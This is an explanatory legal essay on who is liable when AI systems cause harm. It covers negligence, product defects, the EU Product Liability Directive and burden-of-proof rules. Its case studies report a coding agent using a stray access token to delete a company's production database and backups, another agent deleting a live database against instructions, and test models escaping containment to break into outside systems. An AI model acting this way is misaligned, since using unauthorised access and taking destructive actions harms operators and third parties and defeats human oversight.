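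### Employees, contractors and software

Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' carelessness at work, so the hospital would have to pay for a careless mistake by the nurse or the pharmacist even if its own procedures were sound.

This changes how the moral crumple zone works in civil law. Uber settled with the pedestrian's family, while the driver took the criminal blame. An employee who approves a bad output is more likely to lose their job or professional licence than to pay the damages. An independent contractor who approves one has less protection, because the hiring firm is generally not vicariously liable. A developer may also benefit from blaming the hospital's pharmacist, because the hospital must pay for any fault shifted to the pharmacist.

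An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal agent, meaning a person or organisation with authority to act for another. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly. The hospital is therefore vicariously liable for the nurse's carelessness but not for the planning model's mistakes. To close this gap, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating companies as if they employed the algorithms they control and benefit from.

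Treating software as an instrument also prevents firms from shifting blame to it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statement. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the chatbot was part of its website.

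### California's AB 316

A California law, AB 316, applies a similar principle. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California lawsuit, the hospital could not escape liability by arguing that the planning model had skipped the check autonomously.

AB 316 mainly saves the family from arguing about whether the machine was responsible. It does not make anyone strictly liable, so the family would still have to prove carelessness. The hospital could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, that the skipped check made no difference, or that the integrator was more at fault.

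### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. In April 2026 it was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Brinsa's account, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

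The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, and cautions that some of the published details come from the agent's own explanation. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blames Cursor and Railway but, as the founder of PocketOS, has an interest in who gets the blame. Each of the four companies could be accused of carelessness.

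| Company | Role | What it may have done carelessly | What it could say in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | User and deployer | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and relied on backups stored with the data | It had given the agent safety rules and did not know the token could delete data |
| Cursor | Integrator | Let the agent send a destructive command without asking anyone | PocketOS controlled which credentials the agent could find |
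| Railway | Cloud host | Gave the token broad powers, and accepted the deletion without a second step | The request came with a valid customer token |
| Anthropic | Model developer | Supplied a model that broke explicit rules, if better training or testing would have prevented this | No current model follows every instruction, and customers know it |

All four could have foreseen the risk. In July 2025, a coding agent from another company, Replit, had deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing, and the incident was widely known among software developers.

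The precautions available to PocketOS, Cursor and Railway look like a small burden compared with the loss of a company's records. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't access it, and Railway could have issued tokens that each allowed only one task. A confirmation step would have helped only if the request went to a person, since an agent that can send a deletion command can probably also confirm it.

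The case against PocketOS depends on what it knew. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company ran the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. If PocketOS did so deliberately, it took an obvious risk. If it thought it had confined the agent to staging and misunderstood what the token could do, Railway's design and documentation deserve more of the scrutiny.

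The case against Anthropic is the weakest on the known facts. One broken rule does not show that the company trained or tested the model carelessly. The evidence would be much stronger if the model had often used credentials it found by chance during internal tests, particularly if Anthropic had not warned its customers.

Even a careless company might not owe negligence damages. American courts often refuse to award them for purely financial losses, especially between businesses that have a contract, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. PocketOS's claims against its suppliers would therefore depend heavily on its contracts with them. The rental businesses would also have difficulty winning negligence damages, and they may have had a contract only with PocketOS.

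### Intrusions by models under test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI model, for example, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody was sure who was liable.

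The roles are simpler here than in the PocketOS case because a company that tests its own model is both developer and deployer. It knows more than anyone else about what the model can do, chooses the task, and controls the barriers between the model and the internet. It cannot blame a customer for giving the model too much access. An outside evaluator that ran a test would have its own duty to contain the model, but the developer would still have to take care over what it gave the evaluator.

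The victims had even less control than a deployer such as PocketOS. Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from people it affects without their choice, such as a patient who does not know that the hospital is using one. Hugging Face was in the second group because it had not agreed to take part in the test. The developer therefore could not rely on terms of use to limit its liability for the intrusion.

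Whether the developers were negligent depends on how well they isolated the models, given what they knew. If a company is testing a model's ability to break into computers, an intrusion is the most obvious consequence of poor isolation. The probability and the possible loss are then both high, so Hand's formula would justify expensive precautions. Weak security on the victim's side could reduce the damages, but it would be unlikely to break the chain of causation, because weaknesses in other people's systems make the escape dangerous.

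Some of the legal uncertainty comes from hacking statutes. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports US Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks these statutes are poorly suited to agents. The main federal statute applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the intrusion. This gap would not defeat a negligence claim, which does not require intent. The rule against recovering purely financial losses is a more serious obstacle, since the victim's main costs may be for investigating the intrusion and securing its systems.

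In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the further possibility that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of harm from AI agents, in which case negligence may be the wrong rule for them.

### The FTC chairman's position

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has been one of the clearest advocates of applying existing law.

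The FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson objected that people can also use pencils and word processors to deceive, and that the FTC had not identified any deceptive review written with Rytr's tool. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it unlawfully. One of his examples was a clockmaker that licensed its trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025 but said it would still pursue those who use AI to break the law, according to JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability*.

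At a Reuters event in September 2026, Ferguson discussed the people who direct AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, audit trails later showed it following instructions. PocketOS is a difficult case for that claim because the agent broke its written rules, though Brinsa observes that it never exceeded the access it had.

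Brinsa also notes that these remarks are not law. The 2024 statement concerns deceptive business practices under the FTC Act, under which private victims cannot sue. It is also easier on suppliers than negligence law. In a negligence suit, a company whose database an agent had deleted would have to prove only that the agent's supplier should have foreseen the danger and failed to take reasonable care, not that the supplier knew what a particular customer was going to do.

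## Deciding whether a product or component was defective

If the family in the dosing case cannot prove that anyone was careless, it may still be able to show that the pipeline or one of its components was defective. The court then judges the product rather than the conduct of the people who made it.

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A ladder with one cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its maker's own design. If every ladder of that model tips over too easily, the design is defective. If the ladder is safe only up to 100 kg and has no label giving that limit, it has a warning defect. Each component in the dosing case could have any of these defects.

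| Component | Manufacturing defect | Design defect | Warning defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-reading camera | This camera left the factory with a scratched lens | Every camera guesses when print is unclear | The developer knew that curved labels caused misreadings and told nobody |
| Planning model | The hospital received a corrupted copy | Every copy sometimes skips checks, and a safer design was available | The developer had measured how often the model skips checks and kept the figure to itself |
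| Weight-entry screen | A faulty installation removed "kg" from one hospital's screens | The screen accepts any number without a unit | The instructions never mention that the screen expects kilograms |

A maker can be liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was available, which takes experts and money.

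Software seldom has manufacturing defects because every copy is the same. A language model complicates this, since one copy can run a check 999 times and skip it once. Its tendency to skip checks is still better understood as part of the design, because the model was the same in every run. The family could compare the failed run to the ladder with the cracked rung, because the developer intended the model to follow its instructions and it didn't, but the rung was cracked before anyone climbed the ladder.

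### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in a foreseeable use. The test suits the camera because anyone would expect a label reader to read clear print. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, also rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

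The test is less useful for the planning model, because patients have no settled idea of how often a model should follow an instruction. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be.

The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law generally requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. But in California, once claimants show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

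This is close to Hand's formula for negligence, so "strict" liability for a design is less strict than the name suggests. But the family does not have to identify the person or meeting responsible for a careless choice.

The obvious alternative for the pipeline is to enforce the 500 mg limit with a line of ordinary code. Because that changes the software around the model, it is evidence of a defect in the integrator's pipeline, not in the developer's model. To prove a defect in the model, the family would need to show that the model itself could have been made safer. For example, its expert might show that a different training method, at a similar cost, would have cut the rate of skipped checks from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

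### When a user's mistake helps to prove the defect

A reasonable design allows for foreseeable mistakes, so the integrator's screen could be defective even if it worked as intended and the nurse typed the wrong number. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, has for years advised hospitals to record weights only in metric units, so the integrator would struggle to argue that a mix-up between pounds and kilograms was unforeseeable.

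A safer screen could compare the weight with the child's age. A child who weighs 20 kg is typically about six, and very few six-year-olds weigh 44 kg. Suppose the integrator's screens will take a million children's weights over their lifetime:

- Nurses enter pounds as kilograms once in 2,000 times, which makes 500 errors.
- One error in 100 leads to a serious injury, which makes five injuries.
- Each injury costs $1 million, and the age check would prevent four of the five, saving $4 million.
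- The check costs $200,000 to build. It also raises 10,000 false alarms, each taking 30 seconds of a nurse's time, which adds about $5,000.

The safer design prevents $4 million of harm for $205,000, so the existing screen fails the risk-utility test. The case against the screen gets stronger the more often nurses make this mistake. The integrator could best argue that frequent false alarms teach nurses to ignore real ones, but it would need evidence from actual use.

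One of the best-known software accidents happened in 1986, when an operator of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected the mistake. The software mishandled the correction, and the machine gave the patient a massive overdose of radiation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software flaw, but its hardware locks prevented overdoses.

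A notice saying "enter kilograms only" might not protect the integrator from liability. In *Uloth v. City Tank* (1978), where a refuse truck injured a worker's foot, Massachusetts's highest court held that a warning is not enough when a slight design change would prevent a serious injury.

The family would still have to prove causation. The misread label would have led to an overdose anyway, so they would have to rely on the rule for multiple sufficient causes in their claim over the screen.

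### Component makers and integrators

An integrator that sells a finished product is responsible for all of it, including parts it bought from others. If the camera is defective, the family can sue the integrator for selling a pipeline that contains it. The hospital is a less likely target for a product claim, because American courts generally treat hospitals as service providers rather than sellers of the equipment they use.

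A component's maker has a narrower responsibility. Under the American Law Institute's summary, the maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. Otherwise, the maker is not liable for what the buyer builds with the component and does not have to inspect it.

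The planning model's developer would say it sold a general-purpose model, told customers the model makes mistakes, and never suggested using it as the only barrier to an overdose. That is a good defence if the developer only provided access to the model, but a much weaker one if its engineers helped write the prompts and assured the integrator that the model would always run the check.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised this issue for AI. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge held that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that the company had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google replied that it had not created, designed or managed the app. The judge was deciding only whether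 the claim could proceed, so the allegations about Google's role were still unproven.

Claims against suppliers can become more important if the integrator runs out of money. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

### Modification and fine-tuning

A maker may escape liability if someone else made the product dangerous after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable. Other states are more willing to hold the maker liable if it could have foreseen the change.

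Fine-tuning a model is also a modification, but not a visible one. If the integrator fine-tuned the planning model, an investigator could replay the accident many times with both the original and fine-tuned versions. If the original skips the check in 1 run in 1,000 and the fine-tuned version skips it in 1 run in 10, the fine-tuning is probably to blame. The original developer might still be liable if it sold the model for fine-tuning, knew that this could weaken safety training and failed to warn its customers.

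### Misuse and terms of use

Makers often argue that the user misused the product. In most of the United States, this argument defeats a claim only if the misuse was unforeseeable, although a user's carelessness can reduce their compensation. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) warns that companies can use contracts to make consumers supervise AI systems they cannot understand, which creates more opportunities to blame human error.

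OpenAI has used its terms in this way. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the *Raine* complaint alleges that ChatGPT's design made the boy's death foreseeable and that its lack of effective safeguards was a design defect. In November 2025, OpenAI responded that he had misused the product, citing terms that require parental consent for minors and prohibit use for self-harm. In *Winters*, a suit about medical advice, a spokesperson pointed to terms against relying on ChatGPT as the only source of medical guidance, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*.

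Such terms may protect a company less than it hopes, because a rule against some use is evidence that the company foresaw it. If the company knows that many users break the rule, the misuse is plainly foreseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly designed for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it never expected medical questions, whatever its terms say.

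The defence is stronger against someone who deliberately and persistently worked around a safeguard, and weakest against people who never used the product, such as the child in the dosing case.

### The revised EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

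The Directive lists software as a product. Germany's draft law covered cloud software and AI systems but not source code on its own or the content of digital files such as e-books, according to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is still responsible for the software's faults, according to PwC's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software*.

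Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive does not separate defects into three kinds. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which would include a nurse's typing mistakes. They must also consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, which would include a camera that sends the planning model a wrong number. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so, which would be strong evidence against a dose-checking program that let an overdose through.

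#### Who can be sued

| Party in the dosing case | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Integrator | Liable for a defective pipeline, including defective components it built in |
| Developer of the camera or planning model | Liable if its component was defective and made the pipeline defective |
| Importer or EU representative of a foreign maker | Liable alongside the maker; if neither exists, a firm that handles the product's storage and dispatch can be liable |
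| Distributor | Liable if no responsible EU-based firm can be found and it does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request |
| Hospital | Not a manufacturer if it bought the pipeline, but may be one if it built the pipeline for its own use |

A component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. Suppose the integrator told the camera's developer to remove the confidence score because it cluttered the screen. The developer could cite that instruction in its defence if the missing score made the pipeline unsafe.

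#### Updates, learning and fine-tuning

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. For software, this defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the planning model ran every check when the hospital bought it and began skipping some after the developer's March update, the developer cannot use this defence.

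Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If the pipeline learns from nurses' corrections and gradually stops running checks that they often override, its maker cannot simply blame the nurses.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and increases the risk or changes the hazard.

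The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. This defence works for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so it may be impossible to identify an unaffected part. The original developer may also remain liable, because "control" includes authorising a modification, and a developer that sells fine-tuning on its own platform has arguably authorised it.

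#### Other defences and excluded losses

Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence would not apply when a language model skips instructions, which is a well-known weakness, but it might apply to an entirely new kind of attack. Countries can limit the defence. Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

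Contracts cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so terms of use protect manufacturers less than they might in the United States. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, as Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* notes. An injured person's own fault can still reduce the award. The Directive also makes some claims easier to prove through presumptions and claimants' rights to evidence.

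The Directive covers only losses suffered by individuals, namely death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and the defective product itself. If faulty software drives a robot mower into a neighbour's greenhouse, the neighbour can claim for the greenhouse, but the owner can't claim for the mower. PocketOS could not have used the Directive to recover the cost of its deleted business database. According to the recitals, which explain the Directive's aims, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Directive.

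#### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many look likely to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Seven had taken only early steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

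Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December.

Delay matters to victims because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

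### AI as a product in US courts

Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. One reason is that product liability law covers objects rather than ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass.

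The judge in *Garcia* made a similar distinction in May 2025, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the alleged defect arose from the app's design rather than from ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before an appeal court could review the decision, which does not bind other courts.

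According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, *Garcia* extends an approach that courts had already applied to social media. AI companies still dispute this approach. In May 2026, Google asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who had used its Gemini chatbot, arguing that the claims about design were really about the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). In suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

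Google's argument is reasonable when a claimant simply relabels an objectionable sentence as a design choice. It is less persuasive when the alleged defect is a missing age check or crisis alert, because a court can assess those without judging what the chatbot said. It would be weaker still in the dosing case, because an instruction to pump 66 ml is hardly the expression of an idea and the pump itself is a physical product.

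California may produce more rulings soon. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases.

### The attorneys general and the AI LEAD Act

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The complaints also allege dangerous medical advice, failures to discourage suicide, and safeguards that users can easily get around. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.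 Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

A court could decide whether OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The suits could still help injured people, because internal documents showing what the company knew about a danger would also be useful in a design or warning claim.

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

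## Who bears the doubt when the cause cannot be proved

Some accidents leave too little evidence for a negligence or defect claim to succeed. The claimant ordinarily has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the negligence or defect more likely than not caused the harm. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

Suppose that, in the dosing case, the pipeline has deleted its image of the vial and staff have thrown the vial away. The log still contains the camera's reading of 10 mg/ml, but a blood test indicates that the child received about 1,320 mg, so the drug must have been twice as strong as the camera's reading. The camera may have misread a clear label, damp in the hospital's storeroom may have made the label illegible, or the manufacturer may have printed the wrong figure. If each explanation has a one-in-three probability, the family cannot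 prove who was responsible for the wrong concentration.

The family could still sue over the skipped check, because the log shows that the planning model never called it. Without the log, they could not prove that either, because they would know only that the child had an infusion and became ill. The hospital and its suppliers would hold most of the other evidence. Courts and legislatures have several ways of helping a claimant in this position.

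### Inferring fault from the accident

*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer carelessness from the accident alone. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. But barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, so the flour dealer had to provide another explanation.

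The traditional American version requires that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and that the claimant did not contribute to it. In most states the jury may then infer carelessness but does not have to.

The first condition is easy to meet in the dosing case, because hospitals rarely give a child more than four times the correct dose unless someone has been careless. The second is much harder to meet, because the hospital controlled the vial, the integrator controlled the connections and two developers controlled the models. The family's best precedent is *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's highest court let him use the inference against all the doctors and nurses in charge of him while he was unconscious, which put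 pressure on them to explain what happened. Many other courts have refused to go that far. A camera developer could also reply that it was never in the room and owed the child no comparable duty of care.

The malfunction doctrine, the equivalent for defective products, lets a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what was wrong. The accident must be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and the evidence must rule out other causes as the sole explanation. In 2013, a federal judge in California let a claim over a Toyota's alleged sudden acceleration go to a jury, even though the claimant's experts had not identified the precise software fault.

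Without the image, the family could not rule out an illegible or misprinted label, so they could not use this doctrine against the camera's developer. They would have a stronger case against the integrator, because the pipeline pumped more than twice its 500 mg limit. Neither the nurse's mistake nor a bad label could be the sole explanation, since the maximum-dose check should have stopped the infusion anyway.

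### Alternative liability

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each hunter had a 50% chance of having fired it, so under the ordinary rule neither would have been liable. California's highest court instead required each man to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable.

This rule, called alternative liability, applies when all the defendants were careless towards the claimant, one of them caused the harm, and the claimant cannot reasonably be expected to prove which. The claimant usually has to sue all of them.

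The hospital and the camera's developer are a little like the two hunters, except that both hunters had certainly been careless. If the camera misread a clear label, the hospital may have stored the vial properly, and if the label was illegible, the developer may have tested the camera properly. The family would therefore need separate evidence against each. For example, test reports might show that the developer never tried the camera on curved labels, and maintenance records might show that the hospital had ignored a leak in the storeroom. If other vials from the same batch had correct labels, the family could probably rule out a printing mistake too. The only remaining question would be whose carelessness caused the wrong reading, and the burden of answering it could then move to the hospital and the developer.

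### Lost and withheld records

A court may also draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality when setting damages.

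US federal courts apply a stricter test when electronic records are lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act only if a party should have kept the record for expected or current litigation, the record was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures to repair the damage. But it must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the record before it can tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to that party.

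The family's remedy therefore depends on why the image was deleted. If the pipeline automatically erased it after 30 days, before anyone connected the child's illness with the infusion, Rule 37(e) would not help them. If their lawyer wrote to the hospital on day 10 and the hospital forgot to turn off the automatic deletion, the judge might let the family present evidence about the loss. If a manager deleted the image after reading the letter, the family would probably get the full inference. Even that inference would apply only against the hospital, not against the camera's developer.

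English judges have more freedom to make adverse findings when evidence is missing. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's worker had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had breached its duty to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence unavailable risks adverse findings. This could help a claimant when an integrator had a duty to log something and never did. Rule 37(e) does not cover that situation because no record ever existed.

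### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines access to evidence with presumptions. Article 9 requires courts to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require a firm to present its evidence in an understandable form. They could, for example, stop an integrator from handing the family a million lines of raw logs. Defendants can ask for evidence from claimants too.

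Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But there are four ways to obtain a presumption of a defect:

| Ground for the presumption | Application when the image is missing |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Applies if the camera's developer has a copy and withholds it, but probably not if nobody has one |
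| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | May apply if the law required the pipeline to log its operation and it could not |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | Probably applies to the pipeline, but not to the camera unless the label was legible |
| The claimant faces excessive difficulty, but shows that a defect is likely | May apply to the camera if other evidence points to a misreading |

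Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. An overdose is typical of a faulty dosing pipeline, so the family's claim against the integrator would be strong even without the image.

The claim against the camera's developer would depend on the last row, where a defect, a causal link or both can be presumed. According to the recitals in the European Union's official text, explaining the inner workings of an AI system is an example of excessive difficulty, and claimants do not have to prove that the difficulty exists. They must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The family could test the same model of camera on other vials from the batch. If the labels were clean and the camera repeatedly read 20 as 10, a misreading would be likely.

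How much this helps claimants depends on the country. German judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so accepting one that is only likely would help considerably. In Ireland, where the normal standard is already "more likely than not", it would help little unless courts interpret "likely" to mean something less. The Directive does not yet apply to any product, so no court has had to decide what "likely" means.

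The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. But if the integrator no longer has the image either, it may lose because of the same uncertainty that would otherwise have defeated the family's claim.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023) explains that both proposals were mainly meant to ease the claimant's burden of proof, and left the definition of fault and the standard of causation to national law.

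Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a court could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. It could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, but only if the claimant proved that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage.

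The presumption would have suited the case of the missing image well. If the family had proved that the camera's developer carelessly left out required tests, they would not have had to prove that better testing would have produced a correct reading of this label. It could also have applied to a deployer such as the hospital, which the product rules usually do not cover.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Fault claims against deployers therefore depend on national rules, which vary. Germany's civil code presumes a treatment error when harm results from a risk that the hospital could fully control, and faulty equipment is a standard example. A family in a country without such a rule might have to prove what the hospital did wrong. National law also governs most claims by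 businesses, including those over lost commercial data, because the product rules cover only individuals.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office scandal is a warning about placing the burden of proof on the person with the least access to the records. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. If Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference.

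When a branch's accounts showed a shortfall, either the sub-postmaster had made a mistake or taken the money, or the Horizon software was wrong. The accounts could look the same in either case. In 2015, for example, a branch worker pressed a key repeatedly because the screen had frozen, and the software recorded one £8,000 transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000.

English criminal courts once required proof that a computer was working properly before accepting its output. The Post Office objected that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements, and in 1997 the Law Commission recommended abolishing the rule. According to the Law Gazette, its repeal in 2000 left a presumption that computers work correctly unless someone shows otherwise. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up this rebuttable presumption as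 "the computer is always right".

Sub-postmasters could rarely rebut the presumption. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that the evidence needed to do so is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

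The burden of proof could fall on the defendant in civil claims too. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000 at his branch in Bridlington. In January 2007 the High Court held that Castleton had to prove his accounts wrong, because he had signed them. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not prove it. The court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

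Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting. In 2019, after 555 sub-postmasters sued together, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. The court called the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure so serious that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court", the CCRC's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases* reports.

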